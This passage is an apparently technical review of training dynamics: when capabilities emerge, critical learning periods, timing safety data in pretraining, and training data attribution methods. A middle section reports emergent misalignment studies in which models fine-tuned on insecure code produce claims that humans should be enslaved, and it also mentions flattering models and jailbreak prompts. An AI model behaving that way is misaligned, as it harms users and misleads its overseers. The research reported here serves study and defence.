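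When a capability appears also depends on the length of the training texts. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied a simplified transformer and found that the time before an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context would roughly quadruple the time. A date found in one training run may therefore not hold for another, even if both use similar data.

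### Suppressing an attention pattern early in training

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) describes an intervention during a chosen window of training. The experiments used versions of BERT, a model in which some attention heads learn to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. In an ordinary run, this behavior appears abruptly during a steep fall in loss between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Soon afterwards, the model gets better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

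They date each of these changes by its onset, the step t that maximizes

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

where f is the score and Δ a fixed number of steps. This finds the point where the curve bends upward most sharply. In the table at the start of this section, with Δ equal to 5,000, it would pick step 10,000, one checkpoint before the largest change. The onsets in BERT remained when the researchers used continuous metrics, so all-or-nothing scoring didn't create them.

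Chen and colleagues then added a term to the training loss that penalized or rewarded attention between grammatical neighbors. These results are averages over three runs of each kind, after 100,000 steps. The grammar score is accuracy on BLiMP, a test of paired sentences, and GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks.

| Treatment of the attention pattern | Loss | GLUE | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
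| None | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed until step 3,000 | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Suppressing the pattern throughout training prevented the usual improvement in grammar, so the model seems to need it. But rewarding the pattern throughout training gave the worst loss, and the pattern's strength didn't predict the model's abilities across ordinary runs with different random seeds. A researcher who looked only at the pattern's strength in finished models could easily have concluded that the pattern didn't matter.

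The best time to stop suppressing the attention pattern was step 3,000, long before the pattern normally appears. The worst was around step 6,000, when the suppressed models were switching to an alternative way of predicting words. Stopping later did less damage, but the pattern then never strengthened abruptly as it usually does. The result was the same when the researchers gave every model 50,000 steps of normal training after the suppression ended, so models suppressed for longer didn't do worse merely because they had less time to recover.

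The effective window therefore came before both the fastest rise and the peak. A curve from an ordinary run wouldn't have revealed this window, because the transition at step 6,000 was clear only when the researchers suppressed the pattern. The benefit of early suppression was small, though, and was no longer significant after longer training.

### Temporary blur in image models

In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) found a window much closer to the fastest rise. In one experiment, they trained networks to classify small photographs that were blurred at first, removed the blur after a chosen number of epochs, and trained for 160 more epochs on clear images. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never fully recovered, and its final error could be three times as high as normal.

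They then blurred the images for 40 epochs at a time, starting at different points. The damage was greatest when the blur started at around epoch 30, in the middle of the period when accuracy normally rises fastest. Blurring did little harm once accuracy had begun to level off. Of these experiments, this one best matches the point of largest change, but a blur that starts at epoch 30 lasts until epoch 70, so the result doesn't show which of those epochs mattered most.

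The kind of change mattered too. Turning the images upside down or shuffling the labels for a while had almost no lasting effect. Replacing the images with random noise did less harm than blurring them, perhaps because the network learns from blurred images that fine detail doesn't exist but learns nothing about images from noise. So there may be a window in training when one change to the data has a lasting effect, but no such window for another change.

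Achille and colleagues also tracked the network's Fisher information, which measures how much small changes to the weights alter its output probabilities. In an undamaged network, Fisher information rose quickly, then fell while accuracy was still slowly improving. Sensitivity to blur closely followed Fisher information. The effective window therefore roughly matched the period when Fisher information was high and accuracy was rising fast, so the choice between level and increment depends here on which quantity researchers measure. Fisher information resembles downstream gain, but it concerns the network's current output rather than its output at the end of training.

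Later research makes these periods look more general but less permanent. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) finds them in much simpler networks, where they depend on the number of layers and the structure of the data. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) repeats the main blur experiment and reports that restarting the learning rate schedule after the blur reduces the lasting damage. Late corrections may therefore fail partly because the learning rate has become too small. That can't be the whole reason, because Achille and colleagues also found a critical period, though a longer one, with a constant learning rate.

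### Misalignment after narrow fine-tuning

Safety researchers have looked for similar transitions in emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task leads to broad misbehavior. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained models to write insecure code, and the models' outputs then included claims that humans should be enslaved.

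Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, looked for the point in training when models become misaligned. They trained 12 open models on insecure code for about 40 steps and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. At each checkpoint, the models completed 240 sentences three times each, and another model rated how well aligned the completions were. Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned with both random seeds. The table lists every run that became misaligned, with the last checkpoint at which its difference from the secure copy wasn't statistically significant.

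| Model | Seed | Last safe step | Task learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | 36 | 99% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | 12 | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 200 | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | 28 | 87% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the coding task before misalignment became detectable. In five of the seven runs, an engineer could have avoided detectable misalignment and kept at least 90% of the task performance by stopping training early. The best time to stop was after the fastest rise in task performance and before the rise in misalignment.

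The misalignment that Schreiber and Goldstein describe as emerging late in training is late mainly relative to the task. In DeepSeek-V3.1 it appeared soon after step 8, a fifth of the way through training. The step at which it appeared also differed by a factor of two between the two Qwen3-235B runs, so a step that is safe in one run may not be safe in the next.

The last safe step also depends on when a test first detects misalignment, and a longer test might have detected it sooner. Schreiber and Goldstein report one sign of this. Under adversarial prompts, the Qwen3-235B model they had stopped early behaved much like the fully trained one, so the change had apparently already begun, although ordinary prompts didn't reveal it. This isn't true of every model, since the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 got worse by only about as much as its secure copy did.

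Early stopping prevents the misalignment, but this doesn't show that the later examples caused it. The models saw the same kind of insecure code throughout training, and the later examples may have had a different effect only because the earlier ones had already changed the model. Shuffling the examples would be a simple test. If misalignment still appeared at about the same step, the timing would depend on how much the model had trained, not on which examples it saw then.

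In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained mostly 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on several narrow datasets, including insecure code and risky financial advice. They found that misalignment emerged more smoothly, in most cases growing roughly with the logarithm of the training loss as the loss fell.

A smooth process like this can still seem to happen late in training. Suppose each halving of the loss adds the same amount of misalignment, and the loss falls from 1.6 to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. When it reaches 0.4, 86% of the drop in loss has happened, but a third of the misalignment is still to come. This explains only part of the difference between the two studies, because a good test should detect the two thirds already present. The models and data also differed. Schreiber and Goldstein saw consistent misalignment from insecure code only in models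 with more than 200 billion parameters.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for a way to teach a model the narrow task without misaligning it. They trained one model on financial advice with several learning rate schedules and searched for pairs of runs in which one run had both better alignment and lower training loss. The largest such advantage shrank as they evaluated more answers, so it was probably noise. If this result holds more widely, stopping early will usually reduce task performance somewhat. Schreiber and Goldstein's medical data support this, since misalignment there was harder to separate from the task and early stopping avoided it in 67% of cases.

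### When to add safety data during pretraining

Developers can also change the data much earlier. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. Each model began with ordinary text with no harmful material. After 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining, the researchers added safety data, which consisted of harmful texts rewritten to explain the dangers, along with examples of refusing harmful requests. A fourth model received no safety data.

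In some versions, the researchers also inserted a special tag into harmful texts. This let them use SafeBeam, which generates several candidate continuations at once and drops those where the model predicts that the tag is likely to come next. The table shows which start times gave the safest models.

| Test | Standard text generation | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
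| After instruction training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further training on math problems | About 20% | 0% |
| Against optimized jailbreak prompts | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

The best start time depends on how the developer will use the model. These experiments don't test either rule directly, because the researchers didn't plot how safety developed during pretraining. But they show that the earliest start isn't always the safest, even though models learn fastest at the beginning.

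Every model kept receiving safety data once it started, so models with neighboring start times differ only in the window between those times. For example, the models that started at 0% and 20% differ only in the first fifth of pretraining. With standard generation, adding safety data during that fifth made the model less safe right after pretraining, but with SafeBeam it made the model safer. Under standard generation, the model that started at 60% was safer than the one that never received safety data, so adding it during the last 40% of pretraining helped.

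This comparison is less helpful to a developer who has a fixed amount of safety data and wants to know when in training to use it, because models that started earlier also saw more of the data. Sam and colleagues reply that timing must matter too, since more data didn't consistently make the models safer. But that result could also occur if a moderate amount of data were best regardless of timing. A fairer test would add the same amount of data in different training windows. The error bars for standard generation also seem to come from repeated sampling of answers, and may leave out the variation between pretraining runs.

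The researchers also trained probes on the finished models to tell safe texts from harmful ones. The probes did best on models that had received tagged safety data from the start. A developer who used probe accuracy to choose when to introduce that data would therefore have picked 0% of the way through training, which was usually best for SafeBeam but not for standard generation.

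## Tracing a behavior to training data

Suppose a finished model flatters its users, and a developer wants to know which training examples caused the flattery. The developer could score every example on the finished model, or go back through training and attribute most of the flattery to the examples the model was learning from when it rose fastest. The influence function and TracIn, two prominent gradient-based methods of training data attribution, differ in roughly this way.

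Both methods need a query, the output the developer wants to explain. They compare the gradient of the model's loss on the query with the gradient of its loss on a training example. If the gradients point in similar directions, training on the example also reduces the loss on the query.

### A snapshot or a running total

The influence function is the snapshot. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, write it as

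influence = g(query)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(example)

where the g terms are the two gradients and H is the Hessian, the curvature of the loss over the whole training set. The inverse Hessian gives more weight to directions in which the loss is flat, because removing one example moves the best weights further in those directions. A positive score means that the loss on the query would rise without the example, so the example helped.

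All three terms use the final weights, so two copies of a text get the same score even if one appeared at the start of training and the other at the end. The formula also assumes that training reached a single best set of weights, which rarely happens in a neural network. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) warns that influence functions may struggle with models that haven't converged. *Concept Influence* (2026) still scores training data at one fixed set of trained weights.

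TracIn keeps a running total instead. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from an exact piece of bookkeeping. If a model trains on one example at a time, we can record how much the loss on the query falls at each step and credit that fall to the example. The credits for all the examples then add up to the total fall in loss. Recording every step is impractical, so the usable version adds up an approximation over saved checkpoints:

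TracIn = η₁ g₁(example)·g₁(query) + η₂ g₂(example)·g₂(query) + …

Here η is the learning rate, and the subscripts show which checkpoint supplies each value.

Garima and colleagues advise taking checkpoints from the part of training where the loss is falling steadily, and taking more of them where it falls faster. They recommend skipping the very beginning, where the loss fluctuates, and the period after convergence, where the gradients are tiny. Using only the final model could give noisy scores. Their advice is close to the rule of choosing the largest change.

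They tested the advice on a handwritten-digit classifier small enough that they could compute the score at every training step. One checkpoint from the middle of training matched those scores better than the last checkpoint did. But the test only measured how well each checkpoint reproduces TracIn, not how well it predicts the effect of removing training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also cautions that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

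The two methods can give different results even for a model with a single weight. Suppose it trains on examples A and B once at an early checkpoint and again at the last step, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 2.

| Gradient | Early checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 4 | 0.5 |
| Example A | 3 | 0.2 |
| Example B | 1 | 1 |

TracIn gives A a score of 0.1 × (12 + 0.1) = 1.21 and B a score of 0.1 × (4 + 0.5) = 0.45. It ranks A higher because A had the larger effect while the loss was falling fast. The influence function gives A a score of 0.5 × 0.2 / 2 = 0.05 and B a score of 0.5 × 1 / 2 = 0.25. It ranks B higher because the model has nearly finished learning A, so A's gradient is now small.

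If the developer wants to know what would happen without A or B, the answer depends on how much of an early change in the weight survives later training. Call that share m. Removing an example changes the final loss on the query by about

- 0.1 × 0.5 × (3m + 0.2) for A
- 0.1 × 0.5 × (m + 1) for B

So A matters more only if m is above 0.4. Each later step keeps 1 − 0.1 × 2, or 80%, of an earlier change. After four later steps, m is 0.41, so A matters more and TracIn has the order right, but after five, m is 0.33, so A matters less and the influence function has the order right. Neither formula contains m, which corresponds to downstream gain in the toy model of layers.

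Garima and colleagues would reply that removal is the wrong test. If the training data contain two copies of a text, deleting either one may change nothing, even though the model learned something from the pair. That is a fair argument if the goal is to explain where a behavior came from, but a developer who plans to delete data still needs to know what the deletion will do.

### Following a change to the end of training

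Unrolled differentiation estimates m by following a small change in the weights through every later training step. Hara and colleagues do this by multiplying the change by I − ηH at each step. With a learning rate of 0.1, a curvature of 1 shrinks the change to 12% of its original size after 20 steps, while a curvature of −1 increases it to 6.7 times its original size. Later training can therefore overwrite or amplify what the model learned from an example.

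Doing this exactly means storing or recomputing the state of the model at every step. Bae and colleagues' method, SOURCE, saves work by dividing training into a few segments and treating the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. The share of a change that survives a segment of K steps is then about

exp(−ηKσ)

where σ is the curvature in the direction of the change. Over 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, a direction with curvature 0.01 keeps 90% of the change and a direction with curvature 1 keeps almost none.

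The same derivation shows that an influence function behaves as if the model had trained on an example for a very long time and that example's gradient had always been what it is at the end. In the one-weight case, suppose the model trains on B at every step and B's gradient is always 1. The surviving changes add up to 0.1 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) = 0.5, which is one divided by the curvature, or the inverse Hessian. Bae and colleagues show that influence functions are approximately SOURCE with a single segment.

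SOURCE did best where that assumption is least realistic. In one test, Bae and colleagues corrupted or relabeled 30% of the data and stopped training after three passes. Influence functions, which had beaten TracIn on fully trained models, now did worse than TracIn, and SOURCE beat both. SOURCE also did well at estimating how one dataset affected a model that was then trained on another.

In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, Wang and colleagues estimate trajectory-specific leave-one-out influence, the effect of deleting an example from one training step while keeping the rest of the run the same. They checked their estimates by repeatedly retraining a small digit classifier with one example removed and the batch order fixed. The estimates correlated strongly with the real effects, whether they removed the example from only the last pass through the data or from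 every pass. Influence functions produced estimates that correlated very weakly with those effects, and they give the same estimate for both kinds of removal.

Bae and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both approximate the curvature in a way that rules out negative values, partly because negative curvature makes the calculation unstable. Their methods can estimate how much of an early contribution later training erases, but they miss amplification caused by negative curvature.

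Wang and colleagues' results for Pythia-410M only partly support attributing a behavior to data from the period of fastest change. Influence peaked briefly early on, while the loss was falling quickly, as expected. But after a long stretch of low influence, it rose again while the loss was falling slowly. Choosing better batches in only the first 2,000 steps gave about half the benefit of choosing them throughout, and choosing them again after step 20,000 brought that to nearly all. The selection experiment avoids a problem with the influence curve, which probably overstates the late rise because they divided each batch's influence by its learning rate, and learning rates usually shrink toward the end of training.

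In one case, they also found that an exact copy of the query wasn't its most influential training example. The query was a text about a military video game. After GPT-2's first pass through the training data, a text about war history ranked higher than the copy, because GPT-2 had seen the copy during the long stretch of low influence. After the second and third passes, the copy ranked first.

### Influence that changes sign

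Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, object to giving each training example a single score. An example that helps early in training may do harm later, and the two effects can cancel when a method adds them up. An example that contributes +3 in one stage and −3 in the next gets a score of zero. That total is correct for deciding whether to delete the example, but it hides that moving the example to a different stage might help.

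They use a version of influence that works at any checkpoint and needs no Hessian. They make many small random changes to the weights around the checkpoint and measure how the losses on two examples vary together:

influence of i on j = −Cov(loss on i, loss on j)

If the changes that lower the loss on one example also lower it on the other, the covariance is positive and the influence is negative, which means that training on the first example lowers the loss on the second.

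Their theory treats a transition as a competition between an old solution and a new one. Let p be the probability of the old solution, and let d(i) be the difference between the two solutions in expected loss on example i. Then

Cov = (average covariance within each solution) + p(1 − p)·d(i)·d(j)

If d is 2 for both examples, the last term is 0.04 when p is 0.99, 0.36 when p is 0.9, and 1 when p is 0.5, so it peaks halfway through the transition. If the new solution is better for one example and worse for the other, the term is negative, and training on either example harms performance on the other. The first term can also change as one solution replaces the other. Under some conditions, influence should therefore peak or change sign at a transition. This theory describes idealized Bayesian learning, and Lee and colleagues say that its link to ordinary gradient descent is still the main theoretical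 gap.

In a test of the predictions, a small linear network learned the features of eight living things. It first learned to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. While the network was separating animals from plants, training on the dog helped it learn the sparrow, since both are animals. Once it started to separate mammals from birds, training on the dog hindered its learning of the sparrow. The influence of one example on another peaked as the network began to learn each new distinction.

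Retraining without the dog gave a similar pattern over time. The main comparison somewhat overstates the match because Lee and colleagues show the settings that correlated best with retraining, although the correlation changed smoothly across other settings. They also removed the dog for only 100 epochs at a time. Doing so around epoch 3,000 hurt learning of the cat the most, and doing so around epoch 6,000 helped the most, consistent with the peaks of influence.

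That experiment measured the loss only during the 100 epochs when the dog was missing. The network trained for 10,000 epochs and had enough capacity to learn all eight items exactly, so the difference in loss would probably have disappeared by the end. A peak in influence at a checkpoint shows when an example most affects the model at that time, which may not be when it most affects the finished model. Unrolled methods estimate the effect on the finished model.

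In Pythia language models, Lee and colleagues measured how training on one type of token influenced the model's predictions of another. For pairs such as opening and closing brackets, training on one improved predictions of the other very early on, but this effect soon reversed as the model learned to tell them apart. Among tokens that complete a repeated pattern, which induction heads predict, training on some began to improve predictions of others after about 128 steps. This effect grew until about step 30,000 and then declined. In a separate run with a checkpoint every 100 steps, influence between repeated tokens jumped as the induction heads formed. The heads' scores started to rise slightly earlier, so the jump in influence wasn't an early sign that they were forming.

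In the most useful experiment for a developer, Lee and colleagues trained a 3-million-parameter transformer for 15,000 steps and, in each run, quadrupled the loss on repeated-pattern tokens during one 500-step window. Every run had the same initial weights and data order.

| Window | Effect on induction heads |
|---|---|
| Steps 0–500 and 1,000–1,500 | Delayed them or prevented stable ones |
| Steps 2,000–2,500 | Little change |
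| Steps 4,000–4,500 and 5,000–5,500 | Formed sooner, as early as step 5,000 |

In the run with no extra weight, the heads formed around step 7,000 and their scores peaked around step 9,000, so the windows that worked best came before both. Those windows coincided with a rapid change in the influence between induction tokens, so a developer could have found them by looking for a large change in influence instead of in the behavior. Because every window was the same length, the later windows didn't succeed just by applying the extra weight for longer. But all the runs shared the same starting weights and data order, so the experiment can't show how much the best window would move with another random seed. Speeding up a capability is also different from changing how strong it ends up.

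### Documents that state a fact

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues found in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) that the documents that state a fact are often not the ones that most change a model's answer about it. A developer who searches for documents that state the fact, instead of computing influence scores, may therefore miss the ones that affect the answer most.

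Researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 365 million web passages and searched all of them for the sources of 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located. They compared a keyword search called BM25, a text-similarity model called Gecko, and their own method, TrackStar, which compares gradients at the final checkpoint. To test whether a method found passages stating the fact, they took one divided by the rank of the first such passage and averaged this over the facts. To test whether the passages changed the answer, they trained the finished model for one extra step on each of the method's top ten passages separately and averaged the rise in the probability of the right answer.

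| Method | Finds passages stating the fact | Rise in probability of the answer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 0.83 |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 2.11 |

TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer more than twice as much as BM25's, although they were less likely to state the fact. In a smaller search over Wikipedia sentences, the sentences TrackStar retrieved raised the probability by 0.90 points, compared with 0.52 for sentences labeled in the dataset as stating the fact.

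Some of TrackStar's passages supported the answer indirectly. For a question about a man's native language, the top passage said he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess. Others mentioned only a similar name. Some were irrelevant, such as a podcast announcement retrieved for a question about where Cadillac was founded. The two kinds of search agreed more as the models grew and trained for longer, so larger models seem to rely more on passages that state the fact directly.

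The extra training step favors a snapshot method because it measures what the final model would learn now, not which passages taught it the fact. Chang and colleagues suspect that the model learned some common facts early, which would leave almost no gradient for them at the end of training. When they asked which country the Munich Symphony Orchestra came from, the top-ranked passage was about an orchestra in Amsterdam. A passage that taught the model about Munich early in training could score close to zero at the final checkpoint, as example A did in the one-weight model.

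Newer research addresses both sides of this distinction. *DataDignity* (2026) trains a separate scoring model to match a response with its source document, so it addresses where the information came from rather than what changed the model. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) varies one property of the training text at a time and finds that redundant text and distractors both make attribution worse. Scoring each document by its highest-scoring tokens instead of its average token score improves the results. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) adds that the examples that most influenced a model in the past are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next. For example, if the model already knows a fact, repeating the passage that taught it would achieve little.

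### Retraining without the data

The usual test of an attribution method is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers retrain the model on many random subsets of the data, often half of it each time. For each subset, they add up the method's scores for the examples in it and use the total to predict the retrained model's output. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, so a score of 1 means the method put the subsets in the right order.

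Adding up scores can fail when examples substitute for each other. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes a model trained on four groups of data that succeeds if it has at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. Removing any single group from the full data changes nothing, so all four would get a leave-one-out score of zero, yet removing groups 1 and 2 together makes the model fail. A developer who deletes only the higher-scoring member of a redundant pair would see no effect and might wrongly conclude that the attribution had failed.

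Random seeds are a bigger practical problem. Two models trained on the same subset can differ because of their initial weights or the order of the data. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measure this with a ratio λ, the variance caused by seeds divided by the variance caused by the choice of data. If researchers average R retrained models per subset, the correlation they observe is

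true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

The table gives the median λ for three tasks, and applies this formula to a method whose predictions are perfect.

| Task | λ | Highest possible correlation, one model per subset | Five models per subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification (CIFAR-10) | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Text classification (QNLI) | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Language modeling (WikiText-2) | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

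In the image task, the seed mattered more than three times as much as which half of the data the model was trained on, so even a perfect method would get a mediocre score if only one model were trained on each subset. The effect of removing a single example is even harder to test. Bae and colleagues found that every method's correlation dropped sharply when the subsets left out just one example, and that averaging attribution scores from ten separately trained models improved most methods considerably.

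Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, compared four methods on GPT-2, which they fine-tuned on WikiText and retrained 400 times.

| Method | What it uses | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Exact derivative through all of training | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | A few segments of training | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | Influence function at one checkpoint | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | Compressed gradients at one checkpoint | 0.184 |

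Methods that follow more of the training did better. *MAGIC* (2025) introduced a method of the same name to calculate the exact influence function for a whole training run, and that method was nearly perfect. This is good evidence for tracking how later training affects an early contribution instead of relying on a snapshot.

The gap between MAGIC and the other methods may be partly due to how the test handles random seeds. If each of the 400 retrained models had its own seed, and the noise matched what Vary and colleagues found on a similar task, no method could score above about 0.85. MAGIC scored 0.983, so the models probably shared the same random choices, unless this setup was much less noisy. If they did share them, MAGIC predicted what one particular run would have done with different data. SOURCE estimates the average effect over many possible data orders, so testing on a single order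 would put it at a disadvantage. A developer who plans to retrain with a new seed should expect MAGIC to predict less accurately than it did in this test.

Which method a developer can use often depends on computation, storage and access. An influence function needs one checkpoint. SOURCE with six checkpoints takes about six times as much computation. MAGIC has to rerun the training and then work backward through it. Its computation grows in proportion to the number of training steps, and its disk space grows with the square root of that number. For open models like Llama, whose developers released only the final weights, outsiders can't use SOURCE or MAGIC on the original pretraining, only on their own fine-tuning. Snapshots can also take up a lot of disk space. Chang and colleagues' compressed gradients took up 87 terabytes. The test itself is also starting to need less computation. Vary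 and colleagues reproduced a standard five-seed evaluation with two to five times fewer retrained models by estimating the seed noise and correcting for it.

A high correlation over random subsets doesn't guarantee that deleting the top-scoring data will work, so some researchers test that directly. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on text that included biosecurity material and used MAGIC to score every token by its effect on a biosecurity test. They then retrained the model without the top-scoring 10% of tokens. The loss on the test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%. They call this a 21-fold increase, but the ratio depends heavily on the very small 0.003, and random removal is a weak baseline.

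A 2025 study by Jaburi and colleagues, which Quirke and colleagues summarize, provides a stronger comparison. The researchers traced emergent misalignment to its training data and removed the data with the highest attribution scores. This reduced the misalignment about as much as removing the data flagged by WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text, and in some cases more. So attribution worked, but often no better than a classifier that uses only the text, not the model.

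Neither experiment tested the rule of attributing a behavior to the data from the period of fastest change. A developer could test it by removing an equal amount of data at random from that period and retraining. If the training data are well shuffled, the removal should have little effect, because the examples from that period are much like those before and after it, and the model would probably just learn the behavior slightly later. The rule is more likely to work when the data arrive in distinct stages, since the period of fastest change may then contain examples that appear at no other time in training.
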